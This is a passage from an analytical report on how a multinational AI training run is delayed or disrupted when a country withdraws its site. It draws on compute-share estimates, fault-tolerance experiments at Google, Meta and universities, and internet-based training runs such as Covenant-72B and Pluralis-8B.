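The right value for *s* is the share of computing speed, which can differ from the share of chips. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing capacity, partly because it relies on slower chips. Using the chip share for *s* would raise the estimated delay from 7 days to 13.

The numbers are different again when capacity is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Ownership matters when a government gives orders to its own companies, but the effect of a host cutting the power depends on where the chips are.

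A country's share of a project could be much larger than its share of the world's chips, because most countries would not take part. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, President Macron of France called in September 2026 for countries such as India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power. If every country except the United States and China joined one run, India's 1.6% of the world's capacity would become about 9% of the project's, and its withdrawal would delay the run by 6 days instead of 1. With fewer members, the shares would be larger. Abecassis and colleagues expected five EU "gigafactories" to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If they were equal in size and each in a different country, each host would have the 20% share used in the worked example. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction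 had not begun on any of them. They also list Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major known AI chip site in operation, so for now those countries would have little to withdraw. Forethought's proposal splits the sites 50/50, so withdrawing either half would delay the run by 60 days.

### When a delay ends the run

By this arithmetic, a run stops completely only if every site leaves. In practice, a long enough delay can persuade the remaining participants to give up, and a shortage of memory can force them to stop.

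The run may face a deadline because the remaining sites have promised their chips to someone else from day 100. If none can extend its booking, the run ends with 88% of the planned training after a 20% withdrawal, or 70% after a 50% one. The participants then have to decide whether the resulting model is worth using.

After a withdrawal, fewer countries share the cost of computing, though the total doesn't rise because the remaining work takes the same number of chip-days whoever does it. Abecassis and colleagues cite a projection that the leading training run of 2027 will cost $2.8 billion. If five countries shared that equally and one left on day 40, it would leave $336 million of work unpaid, or $84 million for each of the other four. If three left then, the remaining two would each have to find about $500 million more, nearly as much as each had originally agreed to pay for the whole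 run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month, so 15 extra days of training would also cost each such site about $100 million in lost rent.

Competition can also make a late model pointless. According to a second-hand summary in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about 6.5 months. With 60 days of training left, sites providing about 76% of the run's speed would have to withdraw to delay it that long. Only the United States has a share anywhere near that size. A group of middle powers would be in a weaker position because it would start behind. Its rivals would also buy more chips during the delay. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, finds that the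 computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a rival that buys its chips 60 days later can get about 16% more computing power from the same share of the market.

If the sites are small, those that remain may not have enough memory to continue the run. Suppose three sites with 60 chips each divide a model whose training state takes up 10 terabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the 180 chips have 14.4 terabytes, enough for the state and some working space. If one site leaves, the other two have only 9.6 terabytes and can't hold the state. Training would stop until someone found more memory, although the formula would give a delay of 30 days. The engineers might avoid this by moving the optimizer's averages to the computers' ordinary memory, as Meta did, but training would be somewhat slower.

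### What shortens the delay

Replacement chips cut the delay sharply. If the remaining sites bring the run back to full speed *d* days after the withdrawal, the run loses a share *s* of each day's work until then, so it finishes *s* × *d* days late. Replacing a 20% site after 10 days makes the run 2 days late instead of 15. Replacing half the run's chips after 10 days makes it 5 days late instead of 60.

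Replacement chips would have to exist already. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new AI data centre takes about 22 months to build in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, and two to three years in most other countries they studied, so no one could build a replacement during a 100-day run. Renting is more realistic, though the supply of chips was tight in 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as limiting how fast companies can add capacity. But Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers don't use much of the world's AI computing capacity, so some of it could in principle be bought or rented at a high enough price.

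Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025. A project without the United States could replace a lost member's computing capacity by renting from them, but the US government could order them to stop. Abecassis and colleagues advise their proposed partnership to rent as little as possible from foreign owners for similar reasons. India may be another source. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* found in October 2026 that India's domestic computing capacity was severely underused, even at subsidised prices. If India has 1.6% of the world's capacity, that is more than 250,000 H100-equivalents by Stanford's total, though much of it may be in small clusters or busy with other work.

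A project could also keep its own reserve of chips. With five equal sites, a reserve the size of one site, held in a sixth country, would cover the withdrawal of any one of them. If the five hosts held the reserve themselves, each would need spare chips equal to a quarter of a site, because a withdrawing country would take its own spares with it. The project could use the spare chips to answer users' questions during the run and switch them to training if a member left.

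The developers can avoid the delay by settling for less training, and they may lose little by doing so. Heffernan also reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage in training computation would be worth about 13 months of lead, if rivals could not copy a model by training on its answers. That is a little over three months for each of the four doublings, assuming they count equally. Stopping on day 100 with 88% of the planned training therefore gives up about 18 days of lead, while finishing the job takes 15 extra days. If half the sites leave, stopping on day 100 gives up about 51 days of lead, and finishing takes 60 extra days. These figures are rough, because the estimate is for two countries' whole AI industries rather than a single run. If they are roughly right, a developer who loses a partner could finish on time with a slightly weaker model and be about as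 well off as if it had waited.

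## Experiments that remove part of a run on purpose

The delay formula assumes that the remaining sites keep training when a partner disappears. Engineers can test this by breaking a training system on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. At least three teams published such tests on AI training in 2026. Google's engineers published theirs in April, using the learners and syncer described earlier. A group from Rutgers and George Mason universities published *PHOENIX* in July, and Aljbab and Barrak, of Oakland University in Michigan, published their comparison of seven training layouts in October. All three teams wanted to protect runs against hardware failures, and their results apply only partly to a government that withdraws its site.

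### How Google's learners train without a missing partner

Google's engineers cut the model into 24 fragments of similar size. The syncer merges one fragment after every training step, so it covers the whole model every 24 steps. Each learner reports how many steps it has taken, and how much text it has processed, since it last received that fragment. The learners keep training during each merge, which overlaps with the next two steps.

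With the usual quorum of one (*K* = 1), the syncer could merge as soon as a single learner had reported, but it waits a little longer, for what the engineers call a grace window. The window has to fit into the time that the merge leaves unused:

$$\text{slack} = \tau \times t_{\text{step}} - \left(t_{\text{quorum}} + t_{\text{merge}}\right)$$

Here τ, the number of steps that the merge overlaps with, is two. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds, so two steps take 20. If the first learner reports after 1 second and the merge takes 7, the slack is 12 seconds. The software waits for only part of the slack, and in the experiments it never waited longer than one step. The chips keep computing throughout the 20 seconds, so a learner that never reports doesn't delay the others' training.

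The grace window greatly affected the model's quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports an experiment with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest about 18% behind the fastest. When the syncer waited for all eight, goodput (the share of machine time spent on useful steps) was 84%. With a quorum of one and no window, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on tests of image understanding fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the syncer often merged one learner's work at a time. Adding the window kept goodput at 100% and raised the score to 37.0. A quorum of one therefore lets the run continue if nearly every learner leaves, but the model is better when most learners take part in each merge.

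The syncer also gives each learner a weight, *w*, which depends on the number of tokens (pieces of text) it has processed, *n*, and the number of steps it took, *s*:

$$w = n \times \frac{n}{s}$$

A missing learner has a weight of zero, and one that has lost some of its chips has less weight than its remaining computing power would suggest. Suppose two learners have each done 24 steps, one on 24 million tokens and the other, which has lost half its chips, on 12 million. A learner's weight is its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, so with tokens counted in millions, the weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 12 × 0.5 = 6. The smaller learner did half as much work but gets a quarter as much weight. A government that halved its site instead of closing it would therefore reduce its influence over the model by a larger proportion than its computing power.

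### What the goodput figures measure

Google's engineers assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so in a run with 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. When a chip fails, its whole slice (a group of chips wired together) drops out, the learner takes tens of seconds to reorganise, and the slice returns after a random delay. A simulator generated a timeline of these events, which the engineers call a tape, and calculated the goodput from it.

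| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, no elasticity | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Two learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Four learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, elastic training (which lets the run shrink around a fault) raises goodput from 27% to 58%, and dividing the run among eight learners raises it to 88%. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), charts only the 27% and the 88%, and states that the chart comes from simulated runs. The 58% is a fairer baseline for the 88%, because Google's Gemini team already uses elastic training.

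In the table, several learners together reach about the same goodput as one learner running alone on its share of the chips. Eight learners with 1.2 million chips have 150,000 each and reach 88% goodput, as does a single elastic learner with 150,000 chips. A failure stops only the learner it happens in, so each learner behaves like a small run of its own.

If a withdrawal permanently removed one of eight equal learners, the run would lose 12.5% of its machine time, about the same as the 12% lost by a run at 88% goodput. In Google's simulation, however, the loss came in small, brief pieces spread over all the learners. At 1.2 million chips, at least one learner was training 100% of the time with eight learners and 90% of the time with two. A project divided between only two sites would be exposed to ordinary breakdowns as well as to politics, since a fault at one site could coincide with trouble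 at the other.

### How good the models were

Google's engineers trained small models on thousands of physical chips and shrank the batches of text whenever the simulation had slices missing. The results therefore measure how models turn out after an interrupted run, although the failures across 1.2 million chips were simulated.

The main test trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. The model averaged 70.1 on text benchmarks and 58.7 on image benchmarks after conventional training without failures, and 69.8 and 58.6 when eight learners trained it under the failure rate of 1.2 million chips. A second model, a mixture-of-experts model (which uses only part of its weights for each word), scored 68.4 on text either way, and 54.9 against 54.3 on images.

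The differences grew after a light round of further training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the conventional model scored 21.4 and the model from the interrupted run scored 18.3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model from the interrupted run did better, scoring 28.7 to the conventional model's 23.8. A third model, trained by eight learners without failures, scored 35.4 on GSM8K. Differences this large in both directions look mostly like noise, which limits what anyone can conclude from a gap of one or two points elsewhere.

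Using more learners slightly reduces model quality. For a 2-billion-parameter model at 1.2 million simulated chips, the average text score was 55.4 with eight learners and 53.9 with sixteen. Google's engineers expect larger models and more text to make up the difference. The largest model for which they compared quality had 9 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading commercial model.

### A run across four American regions

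Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners that were physically far apart, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and three in the West. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing internet connections between data centres. Each step took about as long as it did with all eight learners in one data centre, because each merge finished within a single training step.

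Conventional training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower, or worse. Google's engineers concede that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning conventional training across regions would first reserve much more bandwidth. The distance between sites barely affected the distributed run. This matters for withdrawal because it removes one practical reason for keeping a run in one country, which makes it more likely that a government will one day host part of someone else's run.

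The published results from this run concern speed and do not describe a region dropping out. The announcement reports that in other tests the system kept training after losing entire learners and added them back when they returned, but it gives no figures for how long they were away or how many were missing at once.

### Where the syncer runs, and what losing part of it would do

The syncer is the part of Google's system most like a single point of control. Its shards run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips because merging needs little computing power. The engineers consider these machines very stable, and their method for handling an absent learner only works if that learner's shard keeps running.

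The engineers have not published where the shards sat in the four-region run. Their bandwidth estimates treat the merge as a ring that passes through every data centre, so they multiply the traffic by 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of data centres. This factor rises from 1 for two data centres to 1.75 for eight. The calculation makes sense only if each data centre has at least one shard. If the four-region run worked this way, the West held three of the eight shards as well as three of the eight learners.

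No published test removes a shard, but the design suggests that doing so would probably stall the merge. The merge is an all-reduce, an operation in which every participant contributes a number and receives the total. A shard can substitute for a missing learner, but nothing can substitute for a missing shard. The learners would at first keep training without detecting the stall. Their copies of the model would diverge, and none of them would receive the count that marks the end.

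Somebody would then have to start a replacement shard or rebuild the syncer with fewer shards. An all-reduce normally leaves every participant with the full result. If the surviving shards each have a complete copy of the merged weights and the outer optimizer's memory, the repair might take minutes. If they hold only parts, the engineers would need a checkpoint. Google's system saves the syncer's state to a storage directory separate from those of the learners, and the country holding that directory would matter more than the country holding most of the chips. Google's engineers describe checkpoints as the fallback for extreme failures that the algorithm was never meant to absorb, and losing a region with its shards would be one of those failures.

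A learner that comes back needs much less help. It stores the syncer's new fragments while it copies a healthy learner's state, then applies them when the transfer finishes. If the links are fast enough, a government could reverse its withdrawal with little disruption to its partners.

### Adding learners and letting them go

The closest thing to a withdrawal in Google's paper is a test of "scavenging", which means using spare chips while they are available. Four learners trained throughout, while another 1, 2, 4 or 12 repeatedly joined and left to imitate chips that are idle at night and busy by day. When the extra 12 left, the run lost three-quarters of its learners at once.

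All the runs used the same amount of text and computation, on a 2-billion-parameter model, and the extra learners were present for half of the work. Simple arithmetic gives the time the run should take, relative to a run with four learners throughout, if *x* is the extra capacity as a share of the original:

$$T = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+x}$$

| Extra learners | Arithmetic | Google's system | Conventional training |
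|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (25% more) | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 (50% more) | 0.833 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 (100% more) | 0.750 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 (300% more) | 0.625 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The times for Google's system are probably calculated, like the goodput. They match the arithmetic in every row, apart from the rounding of 0.625, and the engineers do not say whether they timed the runs. Measured times would probably include at least some time lost while new learners copied their state, and the conventional runs in the last column do show large losses of that kind.

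Measured times would have tested the delay formula, but calculated times can't, because the calculation is equivalent to the formula. Suppose four learners would need 100 days and sixteen would need 25. If twelve of the sixteen leave on day 12.5, when half the work is done, the remaining four need another 50 days, so the run ends on day 62.5. The delay formula, with 75% of the speed gone and 12.5 days left, gives a delay of 37.5 days beyond the planned 25, which is also day 62.5. This agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether a real run would behave this way.

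The quality scores from this test are more useful, because they come from models that the engineers actually trained. The text average was 60.6 with four learners throughout and between 60.7 and 61.3 when learners came and went. The image average was 46.2 with four learners throughout and between 45.2 and 47.2 when they came and went. The error on text held back for testing was at most 0.23% worse. So a run can lose three-quarters of its learners several times and still produce a model about as good as one from a run whose membership never changed.

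A companion test held the number of steps fixed and used the extra learners to process more text. With twelve extra learners for half of the steps, the run used 2.5 times as much computation as with four alone, but its error on held-back text was only 1.3% lower. The text benchmarks did not improve on average, though some image ones did. A developer whose partners left could therefore keep to the planned number of steps, with smaller batches, and end up with an error about 1.3% higher. Small models may gain less from bigger batches than large ones do, so this is weak evidence about a leading run, but it is consistent with the earlier estimate that finishing on time with less training is often a reasonable choice.

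The departures in this test were easy to handle because the extra learners left on a schedule and the original four never left. If the syncer's shards for the extra learners also stayed up, as the design requires, the run never lost any part of its coordinator.

### Killing chips in eight different set-ups

Aljbab and Barrak caused real crashes on eight chips in two machines. Their software killed training processes without warning in three patterns: one crash, two at once, and three spaced 30 seconds apart. The models, an image classifier and some simplified pieces of a language model, were also small.

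Six of the eight set-ups (seven layouts, one of them in two versions) stopped after a single crash. The surviving chips waited about 600 seconds for a message from the crashed chip before reporting an error. That wait is a default setting in PyTorch, the software that most AI developers train with. When Aljbab and Barrak set it to 30 or 120 seconds, the wait changed to match. With ordinary software and default settings, a country that cut its site's power could therefore leave the other sites frozen for ten minutes before any error appeared. The test system could not restart itself, but in practice the stop would be a pause, lasting until engineers restarted the job.

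The asynchronous server kept running after it lost a worker. One chip holds the model, and seven workers send it gradients. The server waits up to 5 seconds for replies and uses whatever has arrived. It detected the dead worker after 5.3 seconds and dropped it. Speed fell by 13.65%, from 226.8 to 195.9 images a second, close to the 14.3% expected from losing one worker in seven. This measurement supports the delay formula's assumption that a run slows in proportion to what it loses. However, the test used only eight chips, and Aljbab and Barrak had set the server to proceed with a single reply, which they acknowledge made survival almost certain.

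The ring of chips, the other survivor, processed about 18% more images a second after the crash, because the dead chip's neighbours had one fewer partner to wait for. But the model did not learn detectably faster. Its error fell by 0.130 after the crash, against 0.126 over the same period in runs without a crash. If a country's withdrawal speeds up the remaining sites in a similar way, the delay will still depend on how much the model learns per day, not on processing speed alone.

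Several crashes together resemble a withdrawal more closely than a single crash does, and they were much harder to survive. Two at once stopped the pipeline each time. A layout that splits each layer between chips recovered in two runs out of five, and a mixture of three layouts in three out of five, after an average of more than three minutes. The ring was the only layout tested that carried on after three crashes in a row. It finished all 2,000 steps in each of five runs and took about 4 seconds on average to recover.

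In one of these failures, the run stopped even though its saved state survived. Aljbab and Barrak tested a method that keeps two spare copies of each chip's state on other chips, which should let a run withstand two crashes. When two chips died in a conventional layout, the surviving chips could not form a new communication group without them, so the run stopped without using the spare copies. These were exploratory runs, with at most two for each combination, but the same thing happened with several other methods of saving state. A run may therefore be unable to restart itself after a country withdraws, even if the remaining partners have a complete checkpoint.

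The spare copies were kept inside one university cluster, either on a file system shared by both machines or in a neighbouring chip's memory. Restoring a small model should take about 17 milliseconds from memory and 155 from disk, but these times are mostly calculated. Of the 133 workable combinations that Aljbab and Barrak report, they watched the system recover or continue in ten and estimated the rest from the size of the state and the speed of the hardware. When they timed the copying separately, it took 20% to 120% longer than estimated.

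They also found that a just-in-time checkpoint took about 0.9 seconds to save 205 megabytes of state per chip and about 10 seconds to save 2.6 gigabytes. The checkpoint doesn't help if the warning is shorter than the save time.

### Replacing a dead machine

Google's failed slices came back, whereas *PHOENIX* treats a broken machine as permanently lost, which is closer to a withdrawal. It keeps idle spares to replace the lost machines. The tests used up to 512 chips on Perlmutter and 64 on Vista, both American supercomputers. During live training, a timer killed processes and triggered communication and storage errors.

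Recovery took 17 seconds with 32 chips and 30 seconds with 512. Most of that time went on rebuilding the connections between machines, and the size of the model made little difference. Restarting the job from a checkpoint on disk took 150 seconds on average, not counting the time to repeat lost steps. The protection added only 4 milliseconds to a 7,312-millisecond step of a 65-billion-parameter model.

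In the team's layout, several groups of machines each hold a full copy of the weights but divide the optimizer's running averages among themselves to save memory. If a machine fails, other groups still have its weights, but its share of the averages would be lost without a backup. The software therefore copies each machine's averages to the memory of a machine in another group at every step, and a replacement machine collects the weights and averages from the surviving machines.

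In a run spread over several countries and merged at every step, a site with a complete copy of the weights may also hold some of the optimizer's averages that no other site has. If that country leaves, the others still have the model but must rebuild those averages. The run could continue, though less smoothly for a while. DiLoCo avoids this problem because each learner keeps all of its own averages.

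Sending spare averages across borders at every step would be impractical for a large model. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, the two averages take up 8 terabytes, which would take about 3.6 hours to send over a link of 5 gigabits per second. The copies in *PHOENIX* travel over the internal network of one supercomputer, Perlmutter, where each machine has 800 gigabits per second to itself. Partners in different countries could copy much less often, but they would lose more work when one of them left.

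The team also considered faults that disable many machines at once, such as a broken network switch, and proposed keeping the copies under different switches. If each switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at any step, the chance of losing some part of the state over 100,000 steps is about one in eight with one spare copy and negligible with two. A project could likewise keep its copies in different countries, although two allied governments may well withdraw on the same day.

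Recovery also depends on having spare machines. The team reserved its spares in advance, in the same supercomputer and under the same operator. After a withdrawal, the other countries could recover this way only if they had idle chips of their own, the expensive reserve discussed earlier.

### How a withdrawal differs from a fault

The most important difference is that none of the three teams tested the loss of the coordinator. Google's design assumes that the syncer's shards stay up. Aljbab and Barrak killed workers but never the server that holds the model, and they did not study network splits. In *PHOENIX*, a separate control service directs the recovery, and the team lists making that service fault-tolerant as future work. These experiments indicate that a country hosting an ordinary site has little power over a run of full replicas. They provide no evidence about a country hosting the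 coordinator, which is the host most likely to have a veto.

A withdrawal also removes a site's chips, its spare copies, any checkpoint storage on the premises and the staff who know how it was set up, all at once. The tests only partly reproduced this. Aljbab and Barrak killed up to three chips in a cluster with four to a machine, so they never removed a whole machine. Google's scavenging test released whole learners, but on a schedule and with the syncer intact. A run that kept the model's only spare copy at the site being withdrawn would pass every test described here but fail in a real withdrawal.

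Random faults hit a system's weak points only occasionally, whereas a government can target them. In a pipeline, it might host the only stage without a spare, or it might wait to withdraw until the newest checkpoint stored abroad is a week old. Fault tests report averages, which are a poor guide to the damage a well-informed host could do by picking the worst day. The host would need to know the system's layout, which its site's operator may or may not share.

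In other respects a withdrawal is easier to handle than the faults in these tests. It happens once, whereas Google's simulated hardware broke every 26 seconds. Governments often give notice. Engineers at the other sites would have hours or days to rebuild the run by hand, so they would not need software that recovers in 40 seconds. For a run with full replicas at every site and a coordinator that survives, the tests are probably harsher than a real withdrawal. This part of the evidence is fairly strong, even though the models were small.

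The last difference is that a single company or university controlled every machine in each test, so a replacement could copy the state from any surviving machine without anyone else's permission. Several countries would need an agreement that allows this, and a departing government might forbid its operator to hand over the newest state. The experiments also cannot measure how partners would behave after one of them leaves, including whether a second would also leave.

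Engineers could already use Google's simulator to answer part of the open question. They can write any disruption into its tapes, so they could permanently remove a learner at a given step and measure the effect on the model's quality. Testing the coordinator would take a real run like the one across four regions, with somebody switching off every machine in one region, including the syncer shards, and leaving them off. None of the three teams has published such a test.

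## What large multi-site and internet-based runs have shown

Developers have also trained models at larger scale than in most of these tests, both inside single companies and on machines belonging to dozens of owners. Equipment failed or left throughout these runs, and the published accounts show how this affected training. They also show which parts of a run the operators kept under their own control.

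### Meta's test on 98,000 chips

In February 2026, Meta published a fault-tolerant system that lets healthy replicas keep training while a broken one recovers. The only full-scale evidence for it is one test, in which Salpekar and colleagues started 12 replicas of 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips each, spread over four neighbouring buildings, and deliberately killed one replica. The whole run stalled for about three minutes, twice as long as the team had expected. A bug that reconfigured connections unnecessarily added 45 seconds, and a flaw in a feature that smooths sudden changes in the cluster's power demand added another 45. The team has solutions for both but has not had 100,000 chips free to repeat the test.

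The 11 remaining replicas then trained at the same speed per chip as before, so the run lost one-twelfth of its speed. This supports the delay formula's assumption that a run slows in proportion to the chips it loses. The run used about 90,000 chips, whereas Aljbab and Barrak's measurement used eight. When the killed replica rejoined, all 12 stalled again for about 100 seconds. A country that withdrew permanently would cause only the first stall.

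Meta's published figures are a mixture of production records, test results and calculations.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on useful training, 32,000 chips, ordinary restarts | 95–97% | Production job |
| Interruptions, 32,000 chips | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | Production job |
| Restart of the whole run, 98,000 chips | Up to 10 minutes | Tests, with little or no repetition |
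| Stall when one replica dies, 98,000 chips | About 3 minutes | One test |
| Stall when it rejoins | About 100 seconds | The same test |
| Stall when one replica dies, after the two fixes | About 1.5 minutes | Estimate |
| Time spent on useful training, 98,000 chips | 44% with ordinary restarts, 80% with the new system | Calculation |

The 80% assumes that something fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to repair. For 3 of those 10 minutes nobody trains, and for the other 7 the run has 11 of its 12 replicas:

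$$\frac{8 + 7\times\frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

This leaves out the 100-second stall when the replica rejoins, and including it lowers the result to about 71%. The assumed failure rate is also uncertain. If each server holds eight chips, the production rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers would mean one interruption roughly every 50 minutes on 98,000 chips. The percentages matter to a company whose hardware fails often, but the three-minute stall is more useful for judging a withdrawal, which happens once.

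A government that closed one of the four buildings would remove about three replicas at once, if Meta had spread them evenly. Salpekar and colleagues tried losses of that size only on 256 chips, with models that had 3 billion active parameters. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas for 4,000 steps at a time, twice in every 11,000 steps. Progress fluctuated more, but they could not distinguish the overall result from that of an uninterrupted run. They recommend compensating for missing replicas by reducing the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step:

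$$\text{learning rate} = \text{planned rate} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{healthy replicas}}{\text{all replicas}}}$$

With 9 of 12 replicas left, the learning rate would fall by 13%, because fewer replicas process less text per step, which makes the gradient noisier.

Meta would have to change how its system assigns training text before the system could cope with a site leaving permanently. Each replica has its own share of the text, and a replica that fails resumes exactly where it stopped, so that the run neither skips nor repeats anything. If a site never came back, the run would not train on the rest of its share until engineers reassigned it.

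### What developers have disclosed about other runs

Meta's engineers consider it unavoidable to spread a cluster of more than 100,000 chips over several buildings. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data centre, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Kryś and colleagues also say that the large amount of unused fibre-optic cable in the United States could connect distant sites. In 2026 Google trained a model across four regions, which are farther apart than Meta's neighbouring buildings, but the model had only 12 billion parameters.

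Companies have published less about what happens when part of a frontier run disappears. According to Google's report on Gemini 2.5, training now continues automatically on fewer slices of chips after a local failure. Salpekar and colleagues, who quote the report, found no further details. Modal, which rents out computing power, trains language models on spare machines it keeps ready for sudden customer demand. Customers have priority on those machines, so training has to survive losing them at short notice. *Recycling the World Computer*, by Mancuso, presents early results from this work, which uses a fault-tolerant version of DiLoCo on machines from several cloud providers around the world.

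In all these cases, one company controls the whole run and needs no partner's permission to continue it. None of these companies has said that a frontier run crossed a national border.

### INTELLECT-1 and its successors

Runs with many owners are closer to an international project, because each participant can leave without the others' consent. INTELLECT-1, the first large one, began in October 2024 with 4 machines and grew to 14, while contributors came and went. Jaghouar and colleagues planned for this by keeping the learning rate constant after the opening phase, so they could lengthen or shorten the run depending on how much computing power people offered. Single departures caused little disruption.

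A partial failure could be harder to handle than a complete one. The eight chips in each INTELLECT-1 machine belonged to eight separate communication groups, each with its own list of members. If a fault affected only some of the groups, chips in the same machine could have different lists of which machines were still in the run and wait for different partners. Jaghouar and colleagues had not solved this problem when they published. A government might cause it by degrading a site's connection instead of cutting it.

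The largest internet-based runs since then are much bigger, and some let anyone join. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call their 72-billion-parameter model the largest of its kind. They compare it with INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the Psyche Foundation trained on machines from approved contributors. Pluralis Research completed a smaller run with more participants, Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora*. The table multiplies each model's parameters by the tokens it trained on to give a rough measure of computation.

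| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who could join | Participants | Computation (INTELLECT-1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors | 30 in all, up to 14 machines at once | 1 |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | – | 4.8 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with suitable hardware | At least 70 in all, up to 20 counted per round | 7.9 |
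| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone who passed the admission checks | 330 contributed machines in all | 0.4 |

### How Covenant-72B replaced the people who left

Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and held a complete replica of the model. In each round, the replicas trained separately for 20 minutes, taking 30 steps each, and then spent about 70 seconds merging their updates. The software compressed each update by a factor of more than 146 to make the merge that fast over ordinary internet links. A program called the validator scored the updates by whether they reduced the model's error on a sample of text, and chose up to 20 of them. Every participant downloaded the chosen updates and applied their average, which made all the replicas identical again.

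Lidin and colleagues kept more participants than they needed, so that a replacement was ready when somebody left. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted updates from 16.9 of them. Payments through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for contributing computing power, gave newcomers a reason to fill vacant places.

Participation still fell below plan for a while, which lengthened the run. About halfway through, too few participants were contributing to get through the text on the original schedule, so the team held the learning rate constant for an extra 13,500 steps (450 rounds of 30 steps, or nearly a week). This is a rare real example of departures delaying a run without stopping it, though low recruitment probably contributed as much as people leaving.

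The run depended on a few shared services. Participants uploaded their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and downloaded everyone else's from there. The validator decided which updates counted. A government that shut down one participant's machines would have removed one of about 24 interchangeable replicas, but an order to Cloudflare to cut off access would have interrupted every merge until the participants arranged storage elsewhere.

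### How Pluralis-8B absorbed 607 departures

The Pluralis-8B training run is the clearest record of machines constantly leaving. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, about one departure every 95 minutes. Most were consumer graphics cards on home or office internet connections. The run still maintained about 170,000 tokens a second, and the model's error stayed close to that of a reference model trained in one place. The engineers had divided the model into seven stages, with many machines holding each one.

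Pluralis's engineers also killed machines on purpose during smaller trial runs. Removing up to five contributors from one stage while they were sending their weights did not noticeably affect merges among the remaining machines. Killing four of Pluralis's own machines in one stage left some merges incomplete, but later merges returned to normal.

The engineers state that the run "was not decentralized" and that it needed particular machines belonging to Pluralis. Every 20 steps, the machines in each stage averaged their weights. Contributors sent in their weights and received the result, but only Pluralis's machines calculated the average, because an unreliable contributor in that role could have spoiled the merge for everyone. A contributor's machine shut itself down if it failed two of three consecutive merges, because a machine that keeps missing merges drifts away from the others. If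 all of Pluralis's machines had disappeared, there would have been no machines left to calculate the average, and the contributors' machines would probably have shut themselves down after a few dozen steps.

Pluralis also ran the Authorizer, which issued credentials that expired after a short time unless machines renewed them. Without it, new machines could not have joined, and those already in the run would presumably have started to reject one another once their credentials ran out. A country could not have stopped this run by removing hundreds of contributors, so long as enough machines remained in every stage, but it probably could have if it had hosted all of Pluralis's own equipment and withdrawn it.

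### How much participation a run needs

Pluralis's tests on models with about a billion parameters suggest that training gets worse once fewer than about 85% of the machines in a stage succeed in averaging their weights. But Google's scavenging test lost three-quarters of its learners without harming the model, probably because those learners left the run completely. In Pluralis's tests, machines that failed to average stayed in the run and trained on weights that had drifted away from the other machines' weights. Once the engineers removed the failing machines, training recovered fully.

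In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divide a model into blocks that train separately. They simulated slow and unreliable connections on a single chip and discarded updates that arrived too late. With 86% of updates arriving in time, the model was about as good as with all of them (an error of 1.913 against 1.910, where lower is better). They conclude that quality falls sharply below roughly 60%. The evidence for that threshold is weak, because one setting with 22% participation reached a lower error (2.290) than another with 50% (2.445).

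These results suggest that a site does less damage by leaving the run cleanly than by staying in it with a bad connection. A host that wanted to disrupt its partners might do more harm by letting its site miss some merges than by switching it off. The partners could then remove the site, as Pluralis's software does automatically.

### The gap to frontier scale

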